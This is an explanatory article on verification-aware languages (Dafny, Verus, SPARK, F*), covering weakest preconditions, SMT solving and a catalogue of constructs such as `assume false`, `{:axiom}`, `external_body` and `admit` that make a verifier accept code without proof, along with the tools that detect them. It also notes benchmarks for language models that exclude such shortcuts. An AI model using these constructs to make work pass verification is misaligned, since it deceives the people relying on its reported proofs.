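# Escape hatches in verification-aware languages: how programs pass a verifier without being proved

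## How a program verifier decides that code is correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as it should. Testing compares a program's results with the expected ones on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Such proofs are long and mostly routine, so programmers leave as much of the work as they can to a tool.

A verification-aware language joins a tool of this kind to a programming language. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the code must guarantee, next to the code itself, and a built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Well-known examples are Dafny and F*, which are languages in their own right, Verus, which works on Rust programs, and SPARK, which works on a subset of Ada. Amazon Web Services rewrote its policy authorization engine in Dafny and verified it. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche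 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engine handles a billion calls per second.

All four languages also contain escape hatches, constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof. Their effect is easiest to understand by first seeing how verification works without them.

### A method and its contract

Linear search is a common first example. Dafny's *Getting Started with Dafny* builds one step by step, and AdaCore's *SPARK Tutorial* starts from a deliberately faulty one. The Dafny method below searches an array of integers from position `start` onward. It returns the first position that holds `key`, or the array's length if `key` does not occur there.

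```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, start: int, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires 0 <= start <= a.Length
  ensures start <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: start <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
{
  pos := start;
  while pos < a.Length && a[pos] != key
    invariant start <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: start <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
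    decreases a.Length - pos
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `forall j ::` means "for every j". *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a program like this into its specification, implementation and proof annotations. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, also called the method's contract. The two assignments and the loop are the implementation. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines are proof annotations, which help the verifier and don't change what the program does.

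A `requires` clause is a precondition, so the caller of `Search` must make sure that `start` lies within the array or just past its end. An `ensures` clause is a postcondition, which the method guarantees on return. Together, the three postconditions determine the result completely. The returned position must be in range, it must hold the key unless it equals the array's length, and no earlier position from `start` onward may hold the key.

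Loops need invariants because the verifier cannot tell in advance how many times a loop will run. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when execution reaches the loop and again after every pass through its body. Dafny proves that the invariant holds at both points, and after the loop it can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false. This is enough for `Search` because when the loop stops, either `pos` has reached the end of the array or `a[pos]` equals `key`, and the second invariant guarantees that `key` is not at any position already passed.

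If Dafny checked only the invariants, it would also accept a loop with an empty body, which preserves them by changing nothing. The `decreases` line rules out such a loop by naming a termination measure, an expression that must shrink on every pass and cannot fall below a fixed bound. Here the measure is the distance from `pos` to the end of the array. Dafny would have inferred it from the loop condition, but for harder loops the programmer must supply one.

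Sometimes the code and its invariants are right, but the verifier still lacks a step of reasoning. Dafny's *Lemmas and Induction* gives a variant of the search as an example. The method looks for a zero in an array of non-negative numbers in which each element is at most one smaller than the element before it. If the current element is 7, the next zero is at least seven places further on, so the loop can jump seven places at once. Dafny rejects the jump at first because the precondition relates only neighbouring elements. The programmer then writes a lemma, a statement with its own preconditions, postconditions and proof, to establish that none of the skipped elements is zero. The loop invokes the lemma just before jumping. A lemma is ghost code, which exists only for the proof. The verifier checks ghost code, and the compiler erases it from the executable program.

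### From the program to proof obligations

The verifier turns the annotated method into proof obligations, logical formulas that must all be valid for the method to meet its specification. Many of them come from code that carries no annotation. According to Dafny's *Reference Manual*, every array access produces the obligation that its index is in range, and every division the obligation that the divisor is not zero. `Search` produces these main obligations:

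| Place in `Search` | What Dafny must prove |
|---|---|
| On reaching the loop | Both invariants hold when `pos` equals `start` |
| `a[pos]` in the loop condition | `0 <= pos < a.Length` |
| End of the loop body | Both invariants hold again for the new `pos` |
| `decreases` line | `a.Length - pos` has become smaller and stays bounded below |
| End of the method | All three postconditions hold |

When a method calls `Search`, Dafny must also prove that the precondition of `Search` holds at the point of the call. By default, Dafny sends all of a method's proof obligations to the solver in a single batch.

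To get from program text to formulas, verifiers rely on a calculus that Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced. For a piece of code S and a condition R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition on the starting state that is both necessary and sufficient for S to terminate in a state where R holds. It is the weakest such condition because it excludes no starting state from which S would succeed. Two of Dijkstra's rules cover straight-line code, and verifiers add one for `assert`, a statement that claims a condition holds at a given point:

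- Assignment: wp(x := E, R) is R with E in place of every x.
- Sequence: wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)).
- Assertion: wp(assert E, R) = E ∧ R.

The rules work backwards from the end of the code. For x to be at least 3 after x := x + 1, x + 1 must be at least 3 beforehand. Take the loop body of `Search` with an assertion in front of it, and let R be the first invariant, start ≤ pos ≤ a.Length. The assignment rule gives

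wp(pos := pos + 1, R) = start ≤ pos + 1 ≤ a.Length.

The sequence and assertion rules then give

wp(assert pos < a.Length; pos := pos + 1, R) = pos < a.Length ∧ start ≤ pos + 1 ≤ a.Length.

The proof obligation is that the invariants and the loop condition, which hold at the top of the loop body, imply this condition. The loop condition includes `pos < a.Length`, which for integers is the same as `pos + 1 ≤ a.Length`, and the rest follows from the invariant `start ≤ pos`. The proof for the second invariant is similar. After substitution, it covers the positions up to and including `pos`. The old invariant covers all of these except `pos` itself, which is covered by the loop condition `a[pos] ≠ key`.

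The weakest precondition of a whole loop is harder to compute, since it has to allow for any number of passes. Dijkstra uses a theorem to avoid computing it. Suppose that whenever a condition P and the loop condition both hold, the body restores P and lowers a non-negative integer expression t. Then if P holds before the loop, the loop ends with P true and the loop condition false. The theorem needs both P, the invariant, and t, the termination measure, which is why Dafny has a keyword for each. Dijkstra thought that finding them took invention, while writing a conditional statement had become reasonably straightforward. Fifty years later, Ma and colleagues still call writing proof annotations the bottleneck in practice.

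Dijkstra also lists properties that every weakest precondition has. One of them, the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", is that wp(S, false) = false for every S. This means that no program can finish in a state where a contradiction holds, whatever state it starts in.

### What the solver does with them

Dafny translates the program into Boogie, an intermediate language whose own tool does this calculation. The tool produces a formula of the form P ⟹ wp(S, Q), where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (2021) explains that the full formula also has background axioms (statements taken as true without proof) among its premises. Some describe the program's types and functions, and others are declared in the Boogie program itself.

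The formula then goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, usually Z3. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in procedures for theories such as arithmetic and arrays. To prove an obligation, the verifier therefore gives the solver its negation, and the solver searches for a counterexample. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) explains this indirect method for an Eiffel verifier that also runs on Boogie and Z3. For the loop body above, the solver would have to find integers with start ≤ pos and pos < a.Length for which either pos ≥ a.Length or pos + 1 < start. None exist, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the obligation is proved.

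Suppose instead that the programmer had written `pos <= a.Length` in the loop condition, a typical mistake. The array access in that condition still needs `pos < a.Length`, and the solver finds values that violate it, such as an array of length 3 with `pos` equal to 3. Dafny reports that the index may be out of range. Anyone can check such a counterexample by substituting the values, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" gives them nothing comparable to check, a difference that Philipp (2026) stresses in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Verus works in much the same way. It translates Rust through two intermediate languages into queries for Z3 and accepts a function when Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query.

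The solver can also time out or return "unknown", because the formulas are often too hard to settle. A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance because it may mean that the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the proof just needs another hint. An example on Dafny's website computes an integer square root by starting from r = 0 and adding 1 while (r + 1)² ≤ N. The code is correct, but Dafny rejects it until the programmer adds the invariant r² ≤ N.

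When Dafny proves every obligation, it prints a line ending in "N verified, 0 errors", where N is the number of units it checked, and returns exit code 0. If there are verification errors, it returns exit code 4.

### Checking one method at a time

A verifier checks each method separately. When it reaches a call, it ignores the called method's body and uses only its contract. It checks that the precondition holds before the call, then assumes the postconditions hold after it. If `a[0]` is 7 and a program calls `Search(a, 0, 7)`, Dafny can conclude that the result is 0, because any larger result would, by the last postcondition, mean that `a[0]` is not 7.

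A verifier may be unable to prove a true fact about a method call if the method's contract is too weak. Dafny's guide has a method that computes the absolute value of an integer, and its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. After a call with the argument 3, Dafny cannot prove that the result is 3, even though the body returns 3. A method that always returned 0 would also satisfy the contract, and the proof has to hold for every method that satisfies it. Dafny's functions, which consist of a single expression and can appear inside specifications, are an exception because the verifier can normally expand their definitions.

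Modular checking keeps the formulas small and lets a programmer rewrite a method's body without invalidating its callers' proofs. It also makes each proof conditional on the others. The postconditions of `Search` are guaranteed to hold for its callers only if `Search` has been proved, so Dafny's manual counts a program as verified only when all its methods are verified and no unproven assumptions remain. A recursive lemma may use its own postcondition for a smaller case, as in ordinary mathematical induction, but this is valid only because Dafny also proves that the recursion terminates.

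### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Dafny, Verus, SPARK and F* rely on solvers and normally don't produce a complete proof that another program can recheck. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) do. The user builds the proof as an explicit object, step by step, with commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished object. This is laborious. The correctness proofs of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler. To measure how much a solver can prove without help, Bakšys and colleagues translated miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems, into Dafny. Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems with no proof text, while `grind`, Lean's strongest automatic tactic of the solver type, proved 79. The two kinds of tool are also starting to overlap, with a Dafny-style verifier called Velvet built inside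 Lean and an interactive proof mode built for Dafny.

The two kinds of tool differ most in their trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verified result to be reliable. For a Dafny program, it includes the translation into Boogie and then into formulas, the solver, and the compiler that produces the executable. Philipp notes that the translation and the solver are large codebases that change quickly, and that Z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs, which can make it report a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. In a proof assistant, a kernel with far less code takes the solver's place.

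The specification remains part of the trusted base, however small the kernel is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems, notes that a misstated theorem passes the kernel and establishes nothing useful. Ma and colleagues make the same point about programs: "A verifier answers the question it is given". For example, suppose we delete the last postcondition of `Search`, the one that begins with `forall`, and replace the whole body with `pos := a.Length;`. The method no longer reads any element of the array, but Dafny verifies it and reports 0 errors, because the result is in range and the other remaining postcondition applies only to results smaller than the array's length.

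## Why assuming a false statement proves everything

The shortened `Search` passed because its specification was too weak. An `assume` statement can get a wrong program accepted without changing the specification, by adding a premise that the verifier uses without checking. This is harmless if the premise is true, but a false premise can make every proof obligation after it valid, whatever the program does.

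### The rule for `assume`

In a program, `assert` and `assume` look alike, and their weakest preconditions differ by one symbol:

- wp(assert P, Q) = P ∧ Q
- wp(assume P, Q) = P ⟹ Q

To get past `assert P`, the verifier must prove P as well as whatever the rest of the program needs. To get past `assume P`, it only has to prove the rest for states in which P holds. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, a set of lecture notes by Dafny's designer, explains the difference in terms of executions. An execution that reaches `assert P` when P is false goes wrong. An execution that reaches `assume P` when P is false counts as infeasible, and the verifier leaves it out of consideration. Leino therefore words the definition of wp(S, Q) slightly differently from Dijkstra's. It describes the states from which every feasible execution of S avoids errors and, if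 it ends, ends with Q true. (Termination is a separate matter in these notes.)

Later proofs can also use an assertion's condition, because P ∧ Q is equivalent to P ∧ (P ⟹ Q). In effect, `assert P` checks P and then assumes it, while `assume P` skips the check. According to its manual, Dafny reports a failed assertion and then assumes it for the rest of the program, so a second copy of the same assertion causes no second error.

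Now let P be false:

wp(assume false, Q) = (false ⟹ Q) = true, for every Q.

An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. With `assume false`, the premise is never true, so the statement establishes any postcondition from any starting state, even `false`.

Contradictory premises prove any goal, even if none of them is literally `false`. Suppose the premises include both x > 0 and x < 0, and the goal is 1 = 2. Since x > 0 is assumed, "x > 0 or 1 = 2" follows, because an "or" needs only one true side. But x < 0 rules out the first side, which leaves 1 = 2. An SMT solver reaches the same result by looking for an x that satisfies x > 0, x < 0 and 1 ≠ 2. It returns "unsatisfiable" because no x satisfies even the first two conditions. It returns the same result for a genuine proof, although the goal played no part in this one.

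### A method that always returns zero

The following method should return a number at least as large as both of its arguments, but its body always returns 0.

```dafny
method UpperBound(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a
  ensures r >= b
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The method has no precondition, so its weakest precondition must hold for all integers a and b. The assignment rule gives

wp(r := 0, r ≥ a ∧ r ≥ b) = 0 ≥ a ∧ 0 ≥ b.

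This fails for a = 1, whatever b is, and Dafny rejects the method. If we put `assume false;` in front of the assignment, the obligation becomes

false ⟹ (0 ≥ a ∧ 0 ≥ b),

which is true for all a and b. The value a = 1 is no longer a counterexample, because a counterexample would also have to make the premise true. Dafny now reports 0 errors, along with a warning about the assumption. The assignment is unchanged, and the method still returns 0 when a is 1.

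A weaker assumption does less. With `assume a <= 0;` in the same place, the obligation is

a ≤ 0 ⟹ (0 ≥ a ∧ 0 ≥ b),

which simplifies to a ≤ 0 ⟹ b ≤ 0. The assumption yields the first postcondition and contributes nothing to the second, so Dafny still rejects the method. A counterexample is now a = 0 and b = 1.

A programmer could also assume the goal itself, by writing `assume r >= a && r >= b;` after the assignment. The obligation then has the same formula on both sides:

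(0 ≥ a ∧ 0 ≥ b) ⟹ (0 ≥ a ∧ 0 ≥ b).

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023), which combines language models with program verifiers, lists among its basic propositions that any property of a program implies itself. The verifier accepts the Dafny method, but this is again no evidence that the code is right.

The two shortcuts differ in what else they prove. After `assume false`, Dafny would also accept `assert r == 7`. If the program assumed the goal instead, Dafny would reject that assertion, because the execution with a = 0 and b = 0 satisfies the assumption and leaves r at 0. As long as some execution satisfies the goal, assuming it proves only the goal and its consequences. If the body were `r := a - 1`, the assumption r ≥ a would contradict the assignment, and Dafny would accept any assertion after it, just as after `assume false`.

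*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which language models supply missing proof annotations, counts a program as solved only if it verifies, keeps its preconditions and postconditions, and uses neither `assume false` nor an attribute that turns verification off. A rule against cheating should cover more than `assume false`, because a check that searched only for that text would miss a program that assumes the goal itself.

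### How far a contradiction reaches

Any `assume` can be rewritten with `assume false`. The statement `assume P` means the same as `if !P { assume false; }`. An `if` statement must establish Q through whichever branch runs. When P is false, the branch with `assume false` runs, and its weakest precondition is true. When P is true, nothing happens, so Q must already hold. Together this gives

(¬P ⟹ true) ∧ (P ⟹ Q) = P ⟹ Q,

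which is the rule for `assume P`. So an assumption removes from the proof exactly those executions on which it fails. How much damage it does depends on how many executions those are and on how much code they still had to run.

An `assume false` affects only the executions that reach it. If `UpperBound` begins with `if a > 0 { assume false; }`, Dafny ignores the executions with positive `a` but must still prove the postconditions for the others. The verifier must also prove every check that comes before the assumption, since wp(assert E; assume false, Q) = E. If `assume false` is on the last line of a method, Dafny no longer has to prove the postconditions, but it must still check the array accesses above that line. Moving it to the first line also removes the need to check those accesses, every loop invariant, and the precondition of every method the body calls.

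An `assume false` inside a loop body can also affect how Dafny verifies the code after the loop. Suppose x starts at 0, the loop adds 1 to x while x < 10, and the programmer declares the false invariant x = 0. Dafny would normally report that the body breaks the invariant, but with `assume false` at the top of the body, that error disappears. After the loop, Dafny assumes both the invariant x = 0 and the negated loop condition x ≥ 10. These contradict each other, so all the code after the loop verifies.

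To reach other methods, a contradiction needs only a method call. The verifier relies on the called method's postcondition after each call, and in Leino's encoding it does so with an actual `assume` statement. Just before it, another statement gives arbitrary values to the results and to everything the method may modify, so the caller knows only what the postcondition tells it. No programmer wrote this `assume`, and it is harmless if the called method really guarantees its postcondition. But consider a lemma that promises a contradiction:

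```dafny
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  assume false;
}
```

The lemma verifies because of the assumption in its body. Every call to it then acts as an `assume false`, even though the calling method contains no `assume`. The caller can then prove false postconditions, which its own callers assume in turn.

A contract that the verifier takes on trust can have the same effect without containing the word `false`. An example in Dafny's manual declares a method `Random`, whose body is written in another language, so Dafny cannot check it. The method takes a natural number n, and its contract requires the result to be a natural number r with r < n. For n = 0 no such r exists, so after a call to `Random(0)` Dafny can prove anything. The manual suggests adding a precondition that n is not zero. Even then, the external code might return 7 when n is 5. The caller's proof covers only the results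 0 to 4, so the rest of that execution is unproved, as it would be after `assume false`.

An inconsistent axiom reaches furthest, since no call is needed. Leino writes the complete formula for one procedure as

Axs ⟹ wp(Impl, true),

where Axs is the conjunction of all declared axioms and Impl is the procedure's body, with its preconditions turned into assumptions and its postconditions into assertions. Leino's example of axioms concerns musical keyboards. One axiom states that no keyboard has a negative number of keys, and another that the Yamaha DX7 has 61. Suppose someone adds a third, that the DX7 has −1 keys. Axs is now equivalent to false, and the formula is valid for every procedure that the verifier checks with these axioms, including one that sorts an array and has nothing to do with keyboards.

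### Why languages contain `assume`

Verifiers themselves rely on `assume`. Leino's translation assumes each precondition at the start of a method's body and asserts each postcondition at the end. At a call, it asserts the preconditions and assumes the postconditions, so each side may assume what the other has to prove. A programmer's `assume` has no matching assertion, and neither does the postcondition of a method whose body the verifier never checks.

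The translation of loops follows the same principle, and it even contains an `assume false`. For a loop with condition E, invariant J and body S, Leino writes

```
assert J;
havoc xs; assume J;
if (E) { S  assert J; assume false; } else { }
```

Here `havoc xs` gives arbitrary values to the variables that the body changes. Together with `assume J`, it moves the proof to the start of an arbitrary pass through the loop. If E holds, the verifier checks that one run of the body preserves J, and `assume false` then discards that execution. Only executions that leave the loop continue to the code below. Leino admits that `assume false` "strikes many as mysterious" here, but it is safe because the assertion just before it has already checked that the body preserves J.

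Some of the translation's assumptions have no matching assertion in the program. Boogie, the intermediate language, lets a tool mark a condition as "free", so the verifier assumes it without checking it. Dafny's translation does this for facts that hold in every Dafny program, such as the existence of the object on which a method is called. A general argument about the language justifies these assumptions once, so they aren't proved again for each program. If the argument or its implementation is wrong, the verifier can miss real errors. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* raises this concern about Boogie, which inserts further `assume` statements when it removes loops and assignments.

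Programmers mainly use `assume` to postpone work. Dafny's manual describes assuming a fact to get on with the rest of a proof, then later replacing `assume` with `assert`. Dafny issues its warning so that programmers don't forget to make that replacement. A programmer who suppresses the warning with an attribute takes responsibility for the truth of the statement.

Wu and colleagues formalized this way of working as a set of rules for language models. When the verifier cannot prove a goal, a model proposes a property that might help, and the verifier tries to prove the goal assuming that property. If it succeeds, the property becomes the next goal. In their example, x starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass through a loop, and the goal is to prove that x is never 30. The goal follows if x is always divisible by 4, which the verifier can prove separately. The goal also follows if x always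 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but that is false on the first pass, when x is 0, so the rules do not let the procedure report success based on it. Wu and colleagues prove that if the procedure reports success and the verifier is sound, the original property holds.

Other assumptions are permanent because they concern the world outside the program. In Ada, a `pragma` is an instruction to the compiler. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* gives the example of code that relies on a certain integer type having at least 64 bits. Nothing in the program can prove this, so the programmer states it as an assumption and someone checks it against the hardware and compiler documentation.

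Plausible assumptions can be wrong too. *Assume Statements*, part of a tutorial for the Java verifier OpenJML, has a method that searches an array for a zero and returns its position. The tutorial has not yet introduced loop invariants, so it uses an assumption instead. The method verifies, but for an empty array the assumption is false and there is no position to return.

Languages differ in how they treat an assumption at run time. Dafny's `assume` adds no check to the executable. The verifier treats `expect` the same way, but the compiler turns it into a test that stops the program if the condition is false. Ada's `pragma Assume` acts like an assertion at run time, and a compiler setting determines whether the program checks it. Such a check can expose a false assumption, but only for inputs that occur. Dafny's manual recommends writing `assert` and then `expect` with the same condition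 to test whether compiled code agrees with a proof. If `expect` came first, the verifier would assume the condition, and the assertion would pass whether or not the condition was true.

### From the excluded miracle to `assume`

Dijkstra's 1975 calculus could not include `assume`, because its Law of the Excluded Miracle requires wp(S, false) = false for every statement S, and wp(assume false, false) = true.

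The language did have something close to it. A guarded command is a list of statements with a condition, the guard, in front. It may run only if the guard is true, and it can appear only inside an `if` or a loop. For an `if` with guards B₁ to Bₙ and statement lists S₁ to Sₙ, Dijkstra gives the rule

wp(IF, R) = (B₁ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ) ∧ (B₁ ⟹ wp(S₁, R)) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⟹ wp(Sₙ, R)).

Dijkstra's rule for `if` requires at least one guard to be true, because otherwise the program aborts. His example is a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The assignment `m := x` is correct when x ≥ y, so he uses that condition as its guard. An `if` with only this branch has the weakest precondition x ≥ y, so Dijkstra adds a second branch for y ≥ x to cover all inputs. If we write `assume x >= y; m := x` instead, the weakest precondition is `true`. The verifier accepts this program without the second branch because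 the rule for `assume` doesn't require the condition to be true.

In the late 1980s, several researchers abandoned the law. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988), a collection of papers from Oxford, describes how to derive a program from its specification in small steps. A specification [pre, post] is itself a statement in their language. Its weakest precondition for a postcondition R, written wp([pre, post], R), is that pre holds and that post implies R for all values of the variables. A program Q refines P, and can therefore replace it, if wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R) for every R. The specification [true, false], which Morgan calls a miracle, has weakest precondition true for every R, so it refines every program.

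Morgan also lets a guarded command stand alone, with B ⟹ wp(P, R) as the weakest precondition of B → P. This is also the weakest precondition of `assume B; P`. Morgan proves that every miracle can be written as an ordinary program with a suitable guard in front. Joe Morris independently arrived at the same extension. Greg Nelson also dropped Dijkstra's law, and commands that violate it became known as partial commands.

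Morgan compares miracles to negative numbers, which simplify arithmetic by giving an answer to "3 from 2". Suppose a developer wants to set x to 0, may change only x, and mistakenly decides that the last step will be x := y. The first step must then make y equal to 0 without changing y. This is impossible unless y is already 0, so the required step is a miracle. The rules of the calculus don't need extra conditions to prevent such mistakes, because no executable program refines a miracle, and the developer will get stuck and have to go back. If a program P refined a miracle, wp(miracle, false) would imply wp(P, false), but wp(miracle, false) can be true, while wp(P, false) is always false for an executable P.

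Boogie uses the same idea for verification. An early example in Leino and Schulte's *A Verifying Compiler* (2007) is a procedure that chooses between branches, each beginning with an `assume` that serves as Dijkstra's guard. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* defines the meaning of such programs through their traces, the sequences of steps they can take. A trace that reaches a false assertion fails, while one that reaches a false assumption "goes to magic". A procedure is correct if none of its traces fail, so a procedure whose traces all go to magic is correct. *The Trace Modality*, by Steinhöfel and Hähnle, describes the same effect with sets. An `assume` whose condition is false has no traces, and the empty set is contained in any set of allowed traces.

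In the refinement calculus, miracles were safe because nobody could run one. Morgan considered running guarded commands that stand alone, but this would require a computer that backtracks. To find a value v in an array a, for example, it would choose an index i at random, test whether a[i] = v, and return to the choice if the test failed. Dafny's compiler instead leaves the assumption out and compiles the code around it, so the version of `UpperBound` that Dafny verified with `assume false` becomes a program that returns 0.

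## Constructs that switch off proof in Dafny, Verus, SPARK and F*

Besides `assume`, the four languages have constructs that make the verifier accept a contract without checking the body, leave whole pieces of code out of the proof, or turn off a single kind of check. Proof assistants have similar constructs, such as `sorry` in Lean and `Admitted` in Rocq.

### Assumptions inside a body

Dafny, Verus and F* have an `assume` statement, and SPARK has `pragma Assume`. Verus and F* also have `admit`, which takes no condition and makes the verifier accept whatever it still has to prove at that point. The programmer doesn't have to work out which fact is missing.

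The tools differ in how visible they make an assumption. Dafny warns about a plain `assume` and does not return the exit code for success unless the user passes `--allow-warnings`. According to Dafny's manual, a method containing a plain `assume` also will not compile. Adding the attribute `{:axiom}` removes these obstacles, so the `UpperBound` method can be compiled and run once its author writes `assume {:axiom} false`.

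GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK, prints no message about an assumption because, as AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* explains, the user has explicitly declared that the assumption cannot be false. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) points out that Verus still reports "N verified, 0 errors" when a proof assumes what it should establish. According to Verus' *Attributes*, the `--no-cheating` mode flags `assume` statements. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a guide to writing proofs with AI agents, suggests the option `--report_assumes error`, which turns an `assume` or `admit` into an error.

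In Dafny, `assume false` removes the checks after it. In a method with the attribute `{:selective_checking}`, a statement that begins `assume {:start_checking_here}` turns the checks before it into assumptions.

### Contracts without a checked body

A verifier checks a call using only the contract of the called method, so a construct that exempts one body from checking affects the proofs of all its callers. In Dafny, `{:axiom}` exempts the body of a function or method and lets the programmer omit it. The `{:extern}` attribute declares code written in another language, and Dafny assumes that code's postconditions.

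Dafny's verifier can also accept an unproved claim that no keyword marks. If a declaration has an `ensures` clause but no body, the verifier assumes the clause wherever the declaration is called. It also assumes the invariants of a loop without a body in the code after the loop, and the conclusion of a `forall` statement without a body. The verifier accepts the `forall` without a warning, though the compiler reports it.

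Verus uses the attribute `external_body`, which keeps a function's contract and ignores its body. On an executable function, this creates a trusted specification. On a proof function, the Verus equivalent of a lemma, it creates an axiom, which the programmer can also declare directly with `axiom fn`. For a function that somebody else wrote, there is `assume_specification`. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* uses it to describe `swap`, a function in Rust's standard library that exchanges two values:

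```rust
pub assume_specification<T>[ std::mem::swap::<T> ](x: &mut T, y: &mut T)
    ensures
        *x == *old(y),
        *y == *old(x);
```

Here `old` refers to the value before the call. *assume_specification*, in the Verus documentation, notes that the directive can be in a different module from the function, or even a different package. A reviewer who reads only the function's source may therefore miss the specification that Verus assumes when checking its callers.

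Assumptions about traits cover more code. A Rust trait is a list of functions that different types can implement differently. If a programmer specifies that the function `f` in an external trait always returns a value greater than 7, Verus assumes this of every implementation, including those in packages written later.

In F*, `assume val` declares a name and its type without a definition. F* types can contain preconditions and postconditions, so using `assume val` with a lemma's type adds the lemma as an axiom.

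### Code left out of the proof

Dafny's `{:verify false}` switches off more checks than `{:axiom}`. For example, if a method takes an array `a` and has the postcondition `a[10] == 0`, `{:axiom}` stops Dafny from checking whether the body sets that element to zero, but Dafny still reports that the array might have fewer than eleven elements. `{:verify false}` turns off that check too, which is why the manual discourages it. Another attribute, `{:only}`, acts like `{:verify false}` on every other declaration in the file. It is meant for working on one proof at a time and always produces a warning.

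Code can also go unverified because of how someone runs the tool. By default, Dafny verifies only the files listed on the command line, not the files they include. The `--no-verify` option lets a user compile a program without verifying it.

SPARK's `SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes a body from analysis, usually because the body uses Ada features that GNATprove doesn't support. Callers still rely on its contract. Ada's assertion policy can also switch off proof, though less obviously. *Assertion Pragmas* gives an example with the precondition X > 0, the assignment X := X − 1 and the postcondition X > 2. If the policy for postconditions is `Ignore`, the compiled program doesn't test the postcondition, but GNATprove still reports that it might fail. If the policy is `Disable`, GNATprove skips the postcondition too, so it doesn't report the error.

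The Verus attribute `external` makes the verifier ignore an item. This usually adds no assumption, because Verus reports an error if verified code calls an external function. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* notes that programmers commonly avoid this error by wrapping the function in another one marked `external_body`, whose contract then contains the assumption. It is harder to tell whether an `external` trait implementation adds an assumption. For example, `unsafe impl Send for X` tells the Rust compiler that a program may safely move values of type X between threads. Verus ignores this declaration if it is marked `external`, but the Rust compiler doesn't, and Verus relies on the compiler for some of its own trait checks.

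F*'s `admit_smt_queries` option accepts the formulas meant for the solver without solving them. The project's wiki page *Pragmas (#set options, #reset options)* lists it among the options that a source file can set, so the command that runs F* may not show that the option is on.

### Termination and justified warnings

Dafny lets a programmer give up on proving termination by writing `decreases *`. The following method then verifies:

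```dafny
method Spin()
  ensures false
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

`Spin` has the same postcondition as the lemma `Anything`, but here it is harmless because no call to `Spin` ever returns. Dafny's manual therefore says that `decreases *` cannot cause an unsound proof. Lemmas may not use it, since their inductive proofs depend on termination. The drawback is that a sorting method can run forever and still satisfy any postcondition about the sorted array.

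In Verus, `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` lets executable loops and recursive functions omit a termination measure. Even when they have one, Verus doesn't check that the other functions they call terminate. SPARK requires ordinary functions to return, but requires it of procedures only when the programmer adds `Always_Terminates`. F* records possible non-termination in a function's type, as the effect `Dv`.

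SPARK programmers can also dismiss individual complaints. When GNATprove can't prove a check, it prints a message, and a `pragma Annotate` can justify it. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* justifies a possible division by zero in this way, and the code below follows the same pattern:

```ada
Average := Total / Count;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "divide by zero", "Count is at least 1 after the first reading");
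```

`False_Positive` means that the check cannot fail, and `Intentional` means that it can fail but the programmer doesn't consider this a bug. GNATprove treats both the same way. The third argument is a pattern that GNATprove matches against its messages, and the last is an explanation for reviewers.

A justification has much the same effect as an assumption, because GNATprove analyses later code only for executions that passed the earlier checks. If `Count` can be zero, the justification is wrong and may hide further errors in the same execution. A pragma placed after an `if` statement or a loop covers everything inside it, and one placed after a procedure's body covers the whole procedure and its contract.

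### What the tools report

The table below lists the main constructs. `dafny audit` is a separate command that searches a program for them.

| Language | Construct | What goes unchecked | What the tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume P` | The condition P | A warning; `dafny audit` lists it |
| Dafny | `assume {:axiom} P` | The condition P | No warning; `dafny audit` lists it |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a declaration | Whether the body meets the postconditions | `dafny audit` lists it |
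| Dafny | `{:extern}` with a contract | The foreign code | `dafny audit` lists it |
| Dafny | Missing body | Postconditions, loop invariants or the conclusion of a `forall` | `dafny audit` lists it |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | The whole declaration, including its contract | `dafny audit` lists it |
| Dafny | `{:only}` on a declaration | All other declarations in the file | Always a warning |
| Dafny | `decreases *` | Termination | `dafny audit` lists it |
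| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | The condition, or the current goal | The usual verdict; `--no-cheating` flags `assume` |
| Verus | `external_body`, `axiom fn`, `assume_specification` | Whether the code or lemma meets its contract | The usual verdict |
| Verus | `external` | The whole item | An error if verified code refers to it |
| Verus | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Termination | No error for the missing measure |
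| SPARK | `pragma Assume` | The condition | No message |
| SPARK | `SPARK_Mode => Off` | The body | `--assumptions` lists what callers rely on |
| SPARK | Assertion policy `Disable` | The assertions or contracts it names | No message |
| SPARK | `pragma Annotate` | Checks whose messages match the pattern | A warning if the pragma is superfluous |
| F* | `assume`, `admit` | The condition, or the current goal | An error with `--report_assumes error` |
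| F* | `assume val` | The missing definition | No error for its absence |
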